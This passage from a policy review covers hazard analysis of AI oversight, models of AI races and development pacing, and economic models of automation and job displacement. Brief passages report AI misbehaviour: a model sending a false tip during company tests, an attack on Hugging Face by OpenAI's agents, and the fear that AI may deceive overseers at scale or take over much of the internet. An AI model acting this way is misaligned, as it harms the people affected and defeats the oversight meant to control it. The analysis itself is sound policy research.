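STPA can show that feedback is missing, but not how much difference adding it would make. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found. Estimating likelihood would require records of how often safeguards fail inside companies, which aren't public, and no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened. STPA therefore helps describe structure S in the counterfactual test, but it doesn't supply a value for R(*c*, S) or R(*c*, no S).

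Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available approach when data are so scarce. That is reasonable for finding problems, but a regulator who can introduce only one new rule also has to choose which problem to address. In the Philadelphia case, three dates were enough to show that faster detection would have helped much more than faster reporting. With basic operating data from companies, regulators could make similar comparisons elsewhere.

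The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same documents. They used language models to suggest some of the possible accidents and reviewed the suggestions themselves. Barrett and colleagues add that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

A completed analysis can create false confidence. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations often carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. They describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military aircraft. The 737 MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed.

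An AI company could misuse STPA in a similar way. An analyst studying Anthropic's web tests in June might have correctly noted that staff could stop a test too late, but this would have made no difference unless someone had then started checking the records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest regularly giving auditors figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, and the amount of AI-written code each reviewer has to check. A diagram can't replace these figures, although a company might learn to improve them without becoming safer.

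Researchers disagree about how far the method extends to future AI. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it could work for systems much more capable than people. They point out that analysts have used it for organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of employees who are collectively far more capable than the executive. But AI systems may act much faster than employees and deceive on a much larger scale. If an analyst found that no structure could control a proposed system, that would be a strong reason not to build it.

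Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems because they think risk arises from how particular systems operate in the real world. The false tip supports their emphasis on organisations, since the model needed no extraordinary ability to send it. But the incident provides little evidence about whether the same methods would work on a system that was trying to defeat its overseers.

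### Applying the method to job displacement

An STPA analyst can treat any unacceptable outcome as a loss, and Barrett and colleagues include economic collapse among their examples. Kroll and colleagues list lost jobs among the harms that automated systems can cause. None of these studies models job displacement, but an analyst could try to do so using STPA's four steps.

The loss might be a lasting fall in people's income, since losing a job does much less harm to someone who quickly finds another. The hazard would then be a labour market in which AI replaces workers faster than they can find comparable work, and those still looking get too little support.

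The controller is harder to identify. An employer controls its own staffing but usually benefits from a smaller wage bill, so it has little reason to prevent the hazard. A government can use taxes, benefits and training, but each can be unsafe in the four ways STPA considers. It might offer no support, subsidise jobs that were never at risk, start a training programme after people have spent their savings, or end benefits before new jobs appear.

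Suppose AI replaces 10,000 workers a month and 8,000 of them find comparable jobs. If the government's statistics reveal the problem after three months and a training programme takes another nine months to open, 24,000 people will already need the programme when it opens. An analyst could use STPA to identify the delay, but would need an economic model to estimate how many people it affected.

In most market economies, nobody has the authority to decide how many jobs AI may replace. Barrett and colleagues leave the study of systems without a single controller to future work. Analysts have applied CAST to the 2008 financial crisis, which also involved many companies and regulators, but financial regulators already had a duty to keep banks stable. Few governments have accepted a comparable duty to limit job displacement, and many people would oppose one because automation can lower prices.

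The method fits a single employer better. If a government department is replacing its own staff with AI, a minister can set the pace, find out what happens to the people who leave, and stop if too few of them find work.

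## Models of AI races and of rules that slow development

An AI developer that slows down may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't, whereas a minister can slow the automation of one government department without worrying that another will overtake it. Some researchers model the pressure on developers as a race in which companies give up safety for speed. Others calculate how much time a developer would need to make its systems safe, and whether a rule that slows development could provide it, without modelling the race in detail.

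### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described an influential early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team for which skill minus safety is highest. If the winner has chosen a safety level of 0.3, there is a 70% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

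Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If each team considers defeat as bad as disaster, the team behind has nothing to lose by abandoning safety altogether. The leader can then afford a safety level of only 0.3, because anything higher would let the other team win. If each team instead valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, since the team behind would gain nothing by winning recklessly. The risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. For two teams, the leader's safety level is

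*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the size of the lead and *e* is the hostility between the teams, from 0 to 1.

Adding teams can increase the danger, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. This weakens the case for policies that make companies publish their test results, although the model doesn't cover information that helps companies make AI safer.

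*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the same trade-off between safety and performance in other arms races. Countries have seldom used biological weapons, perhaps partly because the weapons are quite likely to infect the people who use them. An AI disaster would also hurt the company that caused it, but in more recent models this isn't enough to stop the race.

### Why companies keep racing

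Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

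Having more companies shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power. Two companies with 50 units each might each use 30 for speed and 20 for safety. Five companies with 20 units each might feel more pressure and each use 16 for speed and 4 for safety. The industry's total for speed would rise from 60 units to 80, and the winner would have used 4 units for safety instead of 20.

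In the model, being the first to build AGI also has a negative expected value when the number of companies exceeds a critical number. Suppose being first is worth $100 billion to a company if AGI is safe, and doom would cost the company $300 billion whoever caused it. If the risk of doom is 10%, being first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300, or $60 billion. If more competitors push the risk to 30%, being first is worth −$20 billion, and the company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But it keeps racing because losing to a rival is worth −$90 billion, since the company would face the same risk of doom without any of the profit.

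This may explain why some executives warn of disaster, ask for regulation and still invest billions in AI. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, says in an article on the model that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to governments. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are both accelerating because a country that waits risks letting the other move first.

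The models show how a race can be sensible for each competitor and terrible for all of them, but they don't establish that today's developers are in this position. The critical number depends on quantities nobody has measured, including how much safety a given amount of spending buys. Companies may also race for the simpler reason that they think the risk is low or believe they are more careful than their rivals.

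Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes the assumption that competition has to reduce safety. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, other companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that a company that wants to lead this "race to the top" also has to race for capabilities, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

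### When policy makes the race safer

The effect of limiting companies' resources depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Below it, giving each company more computing power can reduce the risk of doom, because the company can do more safety work. Above it, extra resources increase the risk, so a limit would reduce it. A government that restricted chips without knowing which case applied might delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

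Consolidation is more reliable in the model, because fewer companies divide the same resources and each is under less pressure to hurry. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the remaining companies, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. But an industry of two companies would also concentrate power in very few hands, which Davidson considered the most likely form of disempowerment.

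If one company convincingly commits to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. But a company can easily break a private promise to spend more on safety, so rivals need some way to check that the company is keeping it. An outside evaluator could confirm what precautions a company takes without revealing how capable its models are. This would avoid the problem Armstrong and colleagues found, that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities.

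A government could also enter the race with its own cautious project, which would provide a safer route to AGI and, in the model, encourage private companies to be more careful. A public project determined to win would just add another competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these policies help in some circumstances.

### Hazard rates

Armstrong and colleagues treat disaster as a single gamble that happens when the first team finishes. To study slower development, it helps to follow the danger month by month with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the rates over time gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is then

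P = 1 − e^(−*H*),

where e^(−*H*) is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The estimate by Cappelen and colleagues that a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 63% over 1,000 years follows the same rule, with *H* = 1.

The hazard might rise as AI becomes more capable and fall as people learn how to control it. A regulator who slows development hopes that people's ability to control AI will catch up with its capabilities.

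### Gan's risk ceiling and deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who promises both a ceiling on the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of human control and a deadline. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead if development slows.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The proposals cover the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

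The developer divides its compute, meaning its chips and the data centres and electricity that run them, among three uses. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The hazard at any time is

λ = (*h* + *k* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running a model of the current strength, and it lasts as long as the model runs. The term *k* × pace is the danger of moving to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads that danger over more months without reducing the total. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and every increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. Extra time therefore helps only if researchers use it to learn more about safety. Otherwise, a slower developer spends longer running dangerous models.

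In Gan's scenario, if AI development runs at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is most capable and improving fastest. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 0.016 each. At full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling in the fourteenth month.

### Why half the assumed productivity fails

Gan tests whether the regulator can keep both promises with a short calculation:

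1. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.
2. This is about 57 times the ceiling. To get below the ceiling, researchers must halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If the developer used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. Multiplying the rounded figures gives 16.8 months, and the exact figures give 17.2.
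4. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the 18 months of full-speed development plus a delay of 12.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 times, as productive as Gan assumed.

The table shows what happens if safety research is less productive.

| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Least time needed | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17.2 months | Yes |
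| 0.69 | 24.9 months | Yes, with the policy described below |
| 0.57 | 30 months | Unknown |
| 0.50 | 34.4 months | No |

At half the assumed productivity, each halving takes nearly six months, so the final model would exceed the ceiling even if the developer spent all 30 months on safety research alone. The regulator would have to allow a delay of at least 16 months instead of 12, or raise the ceiling from 0.0492 to at least 0.08.

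Besides passing the test, a developer needs enough compute left over to build the next model. In Gan's solution, the developer does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much and can follow the original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan could neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

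### From 75% to 8%, and what it costs

If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the productivity Gan assumed. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because full-speed development would be even more dangerous if safety research were less productive. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

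Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and their average loss over five years looks small because AI services become much more valuable afterwards. A real company would struggle to survive that long without revenue, and its customers would look for another supplier. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, a policy with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The developer would do only safety research for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but about half of it over two years, and the risk at the assumed productivity would be 8%.

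Gan took the 75% figure from the AI Futures Project, so the model provides no evidence that full-speed development is that dangerous. Gan also inferred the productivity of safety research from that group's judgement that strict regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Other forecasters estimate much lower risks. If the full-speed risk were 10% and all the hazards and the ceiling shrank in proportion, the same policy would reduce the risk to about 0.6%. The required productivity and the cost to customers would be unchanged, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 67.

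Gan models the rival only as a deadline, assuming that a 12-month delay is safe and a 13-month delay is not. A real rival might slow down too, speed up when it saw an opportunity, or steal the leader's models. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that outsiders can measure the hazard, which nobody can currently do. For the counterfactual test, the model therefore estimates what a perfectly enforced structure could achieve.

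A developer whose hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% probability of catastrophe. The probability under Gan's policy is only 8% because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who cares about the total risk would therefore also need to limit the cumulative hazard.

### Controlling compute instead of risk

A regulator could avoid measuring risk by controlling how companies use their compute. The delay is then predictable, but the level of risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A risk ceiling limits the risk, but makes the delay depend on that productivity. In Gan's simulation, a developer that slowed down just enough to stay below the ceiling needed 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

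If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that limited capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer would spend longer with each dangerous model. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, since compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer then passes through the later stages faster. The pause result is fragile because it assumes that moving twice as fast is no more dangerous per step, while many people fear that a sudden jump after a pause would be especially hard to control.

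Researchers also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the process, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it starts immediately, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because early safety knowledge makes every later model safer. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. If productivity tripled and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time to pause would be month nine. The risk would then be 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so pausing too early would do little harm even in this case. Pausing after about month 16 would increase the risk, since the model in use would already be very dangerous.

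The compute for extra safety research also has to come from somewhere. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The first option doesn't delay any new capabilities. Taking compute from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one but also exposes people to the current model for longer.

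### Four ways to slow US developers

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The project suggests starting with the simplest rule and moving on to better but harder ones.

| Option | Example | What inspectors must check | Main difficulty |
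|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | That nobody is training a stronger model | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their compute | Most of the extra time comes at less dangerous stages |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which tasks count as AI research | Inspectors must look closely at what AI systems are doing |
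| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Estimates by several outside assessors | The estimates are subjective, and companies and governments may try to influence them |

The project recommends either minimum shares or older models, but not both. One problem with minimum shares is that regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. Publishing the safety research solves this, because a company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its competitors can read the results.

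The project prefers the risk ceiling because it rewards companies for anything that makes AI safer, including using a less efficient but safer design. But the ceiling is much looser than US aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The ceiling would allow each company a 1% chance every month of permanently disempowering humanity. Three companies at that limit would create a total risk of about 42% over 18 months, or 59% over 30 months if the rule slowed development and prolonged the dangerous period. To keep total risk from rising, a monthly limit therefore has to become stricter as development slows.

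The project thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but expects that China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The one-year estimate is a judgement and could easily be wrong. Better protection against theft might give the United States more time, so the project wants companies to improve their security while they slow down.

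### Amodei's proposals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the companies in the AI race, asked for the race to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed what misaligned systems might do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

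Amodei proposes three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Amodei suggested government waivers because companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call for a slowdown, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

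Amodei considers earlier proposals for a pause premature, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Like Gan's argument, this one depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an encouraging experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But nobody knows how much a gain like this would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

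The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He instead outlines a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. The law would also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

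The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. Even if AI could design a successor overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would allow little more than one a year. At today's speed, a company might spend much of the wait on testing it would have done anyway, in which case the rule would hardly slow it down. Companies might also release many improvements too small to trigger the wait.

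Anthropic is testing a voluntary version that lasts 14 days, which would still allow up to 26 generations a year. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. A six-week delay is about a ninth of the year that Gan's policy requires.

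### Objections to pacing

The Institute for Progress objects that "pacing" is so vague that it covers many different policies, some of which could delay new medicines and economic growth. It would prefer to set thresholds in advance for particular kinds of automated AI research and slow that research only if the danger appears. AI might still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. The rule would avoid an unnecessary slowdown, but regulators would have to recognise the threshold before a company passed it.

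Others distrust the people making the proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. Amodei also says that self-regulation isn't enough and asks for binding rules, so they disagree less about whether a law is needed than about how much influence Amodei should have over it.

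The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. It adds that the evaluators may not be independent, since a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The concern about competition is reasonable, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, keeping new companies out is one way a rule could reduce the risk of doom. A government would have to decide whether that benefit justified higher prices and more concentrated power.

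Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's plan is too weak. Major developers already test their models, so a law requiring tests would change little unless someone could act on the results. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised evaluators the same access as employees, have given them less in order to protect trade secrets. The plan includes a power to block dangerous models, but that power will have little effect if regulators rely on information that companies can shape.

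Governments may not cooperate either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both governments have since shown some interest in safety. Amodei's second essay mentions a White House accord that supports embedded evaluators and a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. The hotline might help after an accident, but it does not slow AI development.

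Time could be the most practical obstacle to slowing AI development through rules. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no one has ever used existing US laws to slow a technology, that writing a new federal rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that a single judge could then suspend it. The project believes the government could act with little preparation. If the reader is right and the dangerous period lasts only 18 months, a government that starts writing a rule when the period begins may not finish until it is over.

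### How much safety is worth

Even an effective rule requires people to give something up, and economists have tried to calculate how much they should accept. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP every year to avoid it could be justified.

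Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. This conclusion depends on the spending being effective, because if safety research achieved nothing, the right amount to spend on it would be zero at any level of risk.

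In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly society should adopt a new technology while it is still learning about the harms. Gradual adoption is best in their model, because people can discover a problem before the technology is widespread. If the possible harm grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't pay for the harm they cause will adopt it too fast. The model is about using a technology, not developing it, so the policies it supports would affect hospitals and banks as well as a few AI companies.

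### What slower development does to jobs

Rules that slow development would delay the most capable models, which could give workers more time to adapt. The AI Futures Project mentions this as one possible benefit. But several of its proposals would also move compute from research to customers. In Gan's scenario, customers receive 45% of compute when development runs at full speed. A rule guaranteeing them at least 70% would increase their share by more than half, and a pause that reserved all compute for customers would more than double it.

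Employers could then get more AI at a lower price, at least until the next model was due. They might replace workers sooner if high prices or limited supply had been holding them back. The Institute for Progress recommends moving resources from risky research to the wider use of existing AI so that people benefit sooner. Gan's learn-first policy would have the opposite effect, because customers of the leading developers would receive no AI services for 30 months. Both kinds of rule could reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the first might speed up job losses and the second might delay them.

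## Models of automation and the policies that change it

Rules for AI developers change the price and supply of AI, but employers still decide which work to give it. Economists usually study that decision by dividing jobs into tasks. Some recent models also include the sales that other companies lose when dismissed workers spend less, a cost that the employer has little reason to consider.

### The task-based model

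In the best-known task-based model of automation, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a range of tasks that people or machines can do. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply, which displaces the people who did it. Automation also lowers costs, so firms may produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks. People also gain work when new tasks arise in which they have an advantage, an effect called reinstatement.

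Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so wages make up 60% of income. If AI takes over ten of those tasks, their share falls to 50%. Total wages still rise if output grows by more than 20%. If ten new tasks for people later replace ten that machines did, the wage share returns to 60%.

Wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds this in its main calibration, where wages rise but output grows faster. Whether AI seems good or bad for workers can therefore depend on whether one looks only at their wages or only at their share of income.

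Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that innovation aimed mostly at replacing people can hold back both wages and productivity. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests changing the benchmarks that AI researchers compete on, so that systems score higher the more they help people. This would influence which tasks AI becomes good at, whereas most policies apply only once employers can buy the technology.

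### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask what happens if AI displaces people faster than new work appears. They model a sector of *N* identical firms, each choosing what share of its tasks to automate. In their example, a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so automating a task saves *s* = 0.70.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. If a firm has already automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI into the next one costs *k*α. With *k* = 1, this cost is almost nothing for the first task and as much as a worker's wage for the last.

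Each displaced worker recovers 30% of their lost income, through a new job or benefits for example. They would have spent half of the remaining 0.70 on the sector's products, so the sector loses ℓ = 0.35 in sales for every automated task. The firm that automated the task bears only 1/*N* of this loss, because all the firms share the sector's customers. It keeps automating until the next task brings no further gain:

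*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, so α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and choose α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. Each firm acting alone therefore automates too much by

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

The table shows the results. Profit is the gain per task compared with no automation, as a percentage of the original wage.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit | Workers' income compared with before |
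|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all firms acting together | 35% | 6.1% | 75.5% |
| Two | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63.3% |
| Ten | 66.5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 51% |

In the most competitive market, firms replace 70% of their workers and end up with no more profit than before. A firm that foresaw this would still automate, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whatever it does, and by holding back it would only miss out on the savings. As in the models of AI races, more competitors make the problem worse, although a monopoly would cause other harms that this model leaves out, such as high prices.

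Better AI can widen the gap too. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating further, but when all of them do so, none gains market share.

No one has shown that this is happening. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, but acknowledge that displacement isn't yet large or fast enough for this pattern to be visible. They describe their result as a weakness in the economy's structure and don't claim that a crisis is under way.

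### Six policy instruments

The model lets readers compare policies while holding AI's abilities fixed. The next table applies its formulas to ten firms with the same starting numbers.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share that maximises their joint profit | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Retraining that raises income recovery from 30% to 70% | 68.5% | 55% | 13.5 |
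| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 65.5% | 35% | 30.5 |
| Agreement among five of the ten firms | 52.5% for members, 66.5% for the others | 35% | 17.5 for members, 31.5 for the others |
| Automation tax of 0.315 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Retraining reduces the gap by making automation less harmful, though firms automate slightly more because displaced workers keep more of their spending power. If retraining led people to better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, firms would automate too little, since each would receive only a tenth of the extra sales.

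**A universal basic income** goes to everyone, whether or not they have lost a job. It raises living standards and sales, but it doesn't change how much a firm saves or loses by automating one more task. Payments only to displaced workers would change this, because they would replace lost income, as successful retraining does. A basic income could widen the gap if higher sales attracted new firms to the sector.

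**A tax on profits** doesn't change the decision either. A firm that keeps 70% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, but foreign ownership of AI may limit how much it collects. In Bastani and colleagues' model, with public services frozen, automation reduces pressure on public budgets by 1.54 percentage points if residents own the new capital. If foreigners own it, automation raises that pressure by 0.2 points, even when governments tax the capital where firms use it.

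**Worker ownership** gives some of the profit to people who spend it in the sector, so each firm bears a little more of the damage it causes. The effect is small when there are many firms, because most of the spending goes to rivals. For the same reason, firms wouldn't share profits voluntarily. If there were ten firms, a firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get only five cents back in sales.

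**Bargaining** can involve a firm and its workers or several firms. Workers might win severance pay, which makes automation more expensive and supports their spending, but the rival firms that lose customers are not part of the negotiation. An agreement among firms would address that loss of customers, but each member would do better by leaving it, and members can't easily check how much the others automate. All ten firms would have to join and comply to close the gap completely.

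**An automation tax** charges each firm for the losses it imposes on the others, which are ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) per task. The right rate is 0.175 with two firms and 0.315 with ten, and it approaches 0.35 as the number of firms grows. At these rates, firms choose to automate 35% of tasks.

The firms benefit from this tax only if they get the money back. With ten firms, each would pay about 11% of the original wage per task, leaving its profit 4.9% of a wage below the level without automation. If the government returned the revenue to firms, each firm's profit would be 6.1% of a wage above that level, but the displaced workers would receive nothing. Spending the revenue on those workers seems fairer and would reduce the tax needed later, but it would give firms a strong reason to oppose the tax.

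Officials would also have to decide what counts as an automated task. They could require payroll and purchasing records that rival firms could never see, but a company may reorganise its work so much that no one can tell which tasks AI has taken over. Firms might also move the work to a country without the tax.

Governments may want to change how they tax work anyway. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, while taxes on labour provide about two thirds of federal revenue. It recommends reforms that increase demand for workers and make revenue less dependent on wages. Lowering taxes on employment would reduce what firms save by replacing people, as an automation tax would.

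RAND also points out that the effect on revenue depends on whether AI companies charge monopoly prices. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, more expensive AI would reduce automation, but firms would still exceed the level that maximises their joint profit by the same amount. If AI cost 0.65 per task instead of 0.30, ten firms would automate 31.5% of their tasks, while the share that maximised their joint profit would fall to zero.

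Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the six policies, only an automation tax can close the gap completely. They expect the right tax rate to fall over time as displaced workers retrain and new occupations appear.

### Where the missing money goes

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend a share *h* there, *N* in the formula for each firm's choice becomes *N*(1 − *h*) + *h*. Ten firms whose owners spend half their profits in the sector behave like 5.5 firms and automate 63.6% of tasks, compared with 66.5% in the basic model. The gap disappears only if the owners spend all their profits there.

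Owners who spend their profits in other sectors still create demand there, so spending lost to one sector isn't necessarily lost to the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. That may be true, but profits from automation can also pay for new jobs in other industries, which would help displaced workers recover their income. The model can't show which effect is larger.

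The calculation of losses also leaves out some of the people who benefit, because it includes only firms' profits and workers' income. In the basic model, firms always produce the same amount, so when spending falls they sell the same goods at a lower price, and customers from outside the sector get more for their money. In their extension to more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates what people gain from lower prices.

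Some economists reject the broader story that AI will destroy demand. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* argues that basic economic principles rule out Citrini Research's scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis in 2028. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite that scenario as an example of public concern, but they make the narrower claim that firms could automate too much without causing an economic collapse.

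### When wages can fall

If automation leaves more people looking for work, wages may fall, and employers then save less by replacing the workers they still have. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with seven firms in which the wage falls by half a percent for every percentage point of tasks automated. The firms automate 44% of tasks, but automating 26% would maximize their joint profit. With fixed wages, the figures would be 65% and 35%. Flexible wages reduce the gap from 30 percentage points to 18, but the remaining workers earn 22% less than they would with fixed wages.

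In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) challenge the conclusion that automating is always a firm's best choice. They consider local services in which a team using AI earns more from each additional customer than AI working largely alone, perhaps because people can customise the work and take responsibility for it. The team also costs more because the firm has to pay it even when business is slow.

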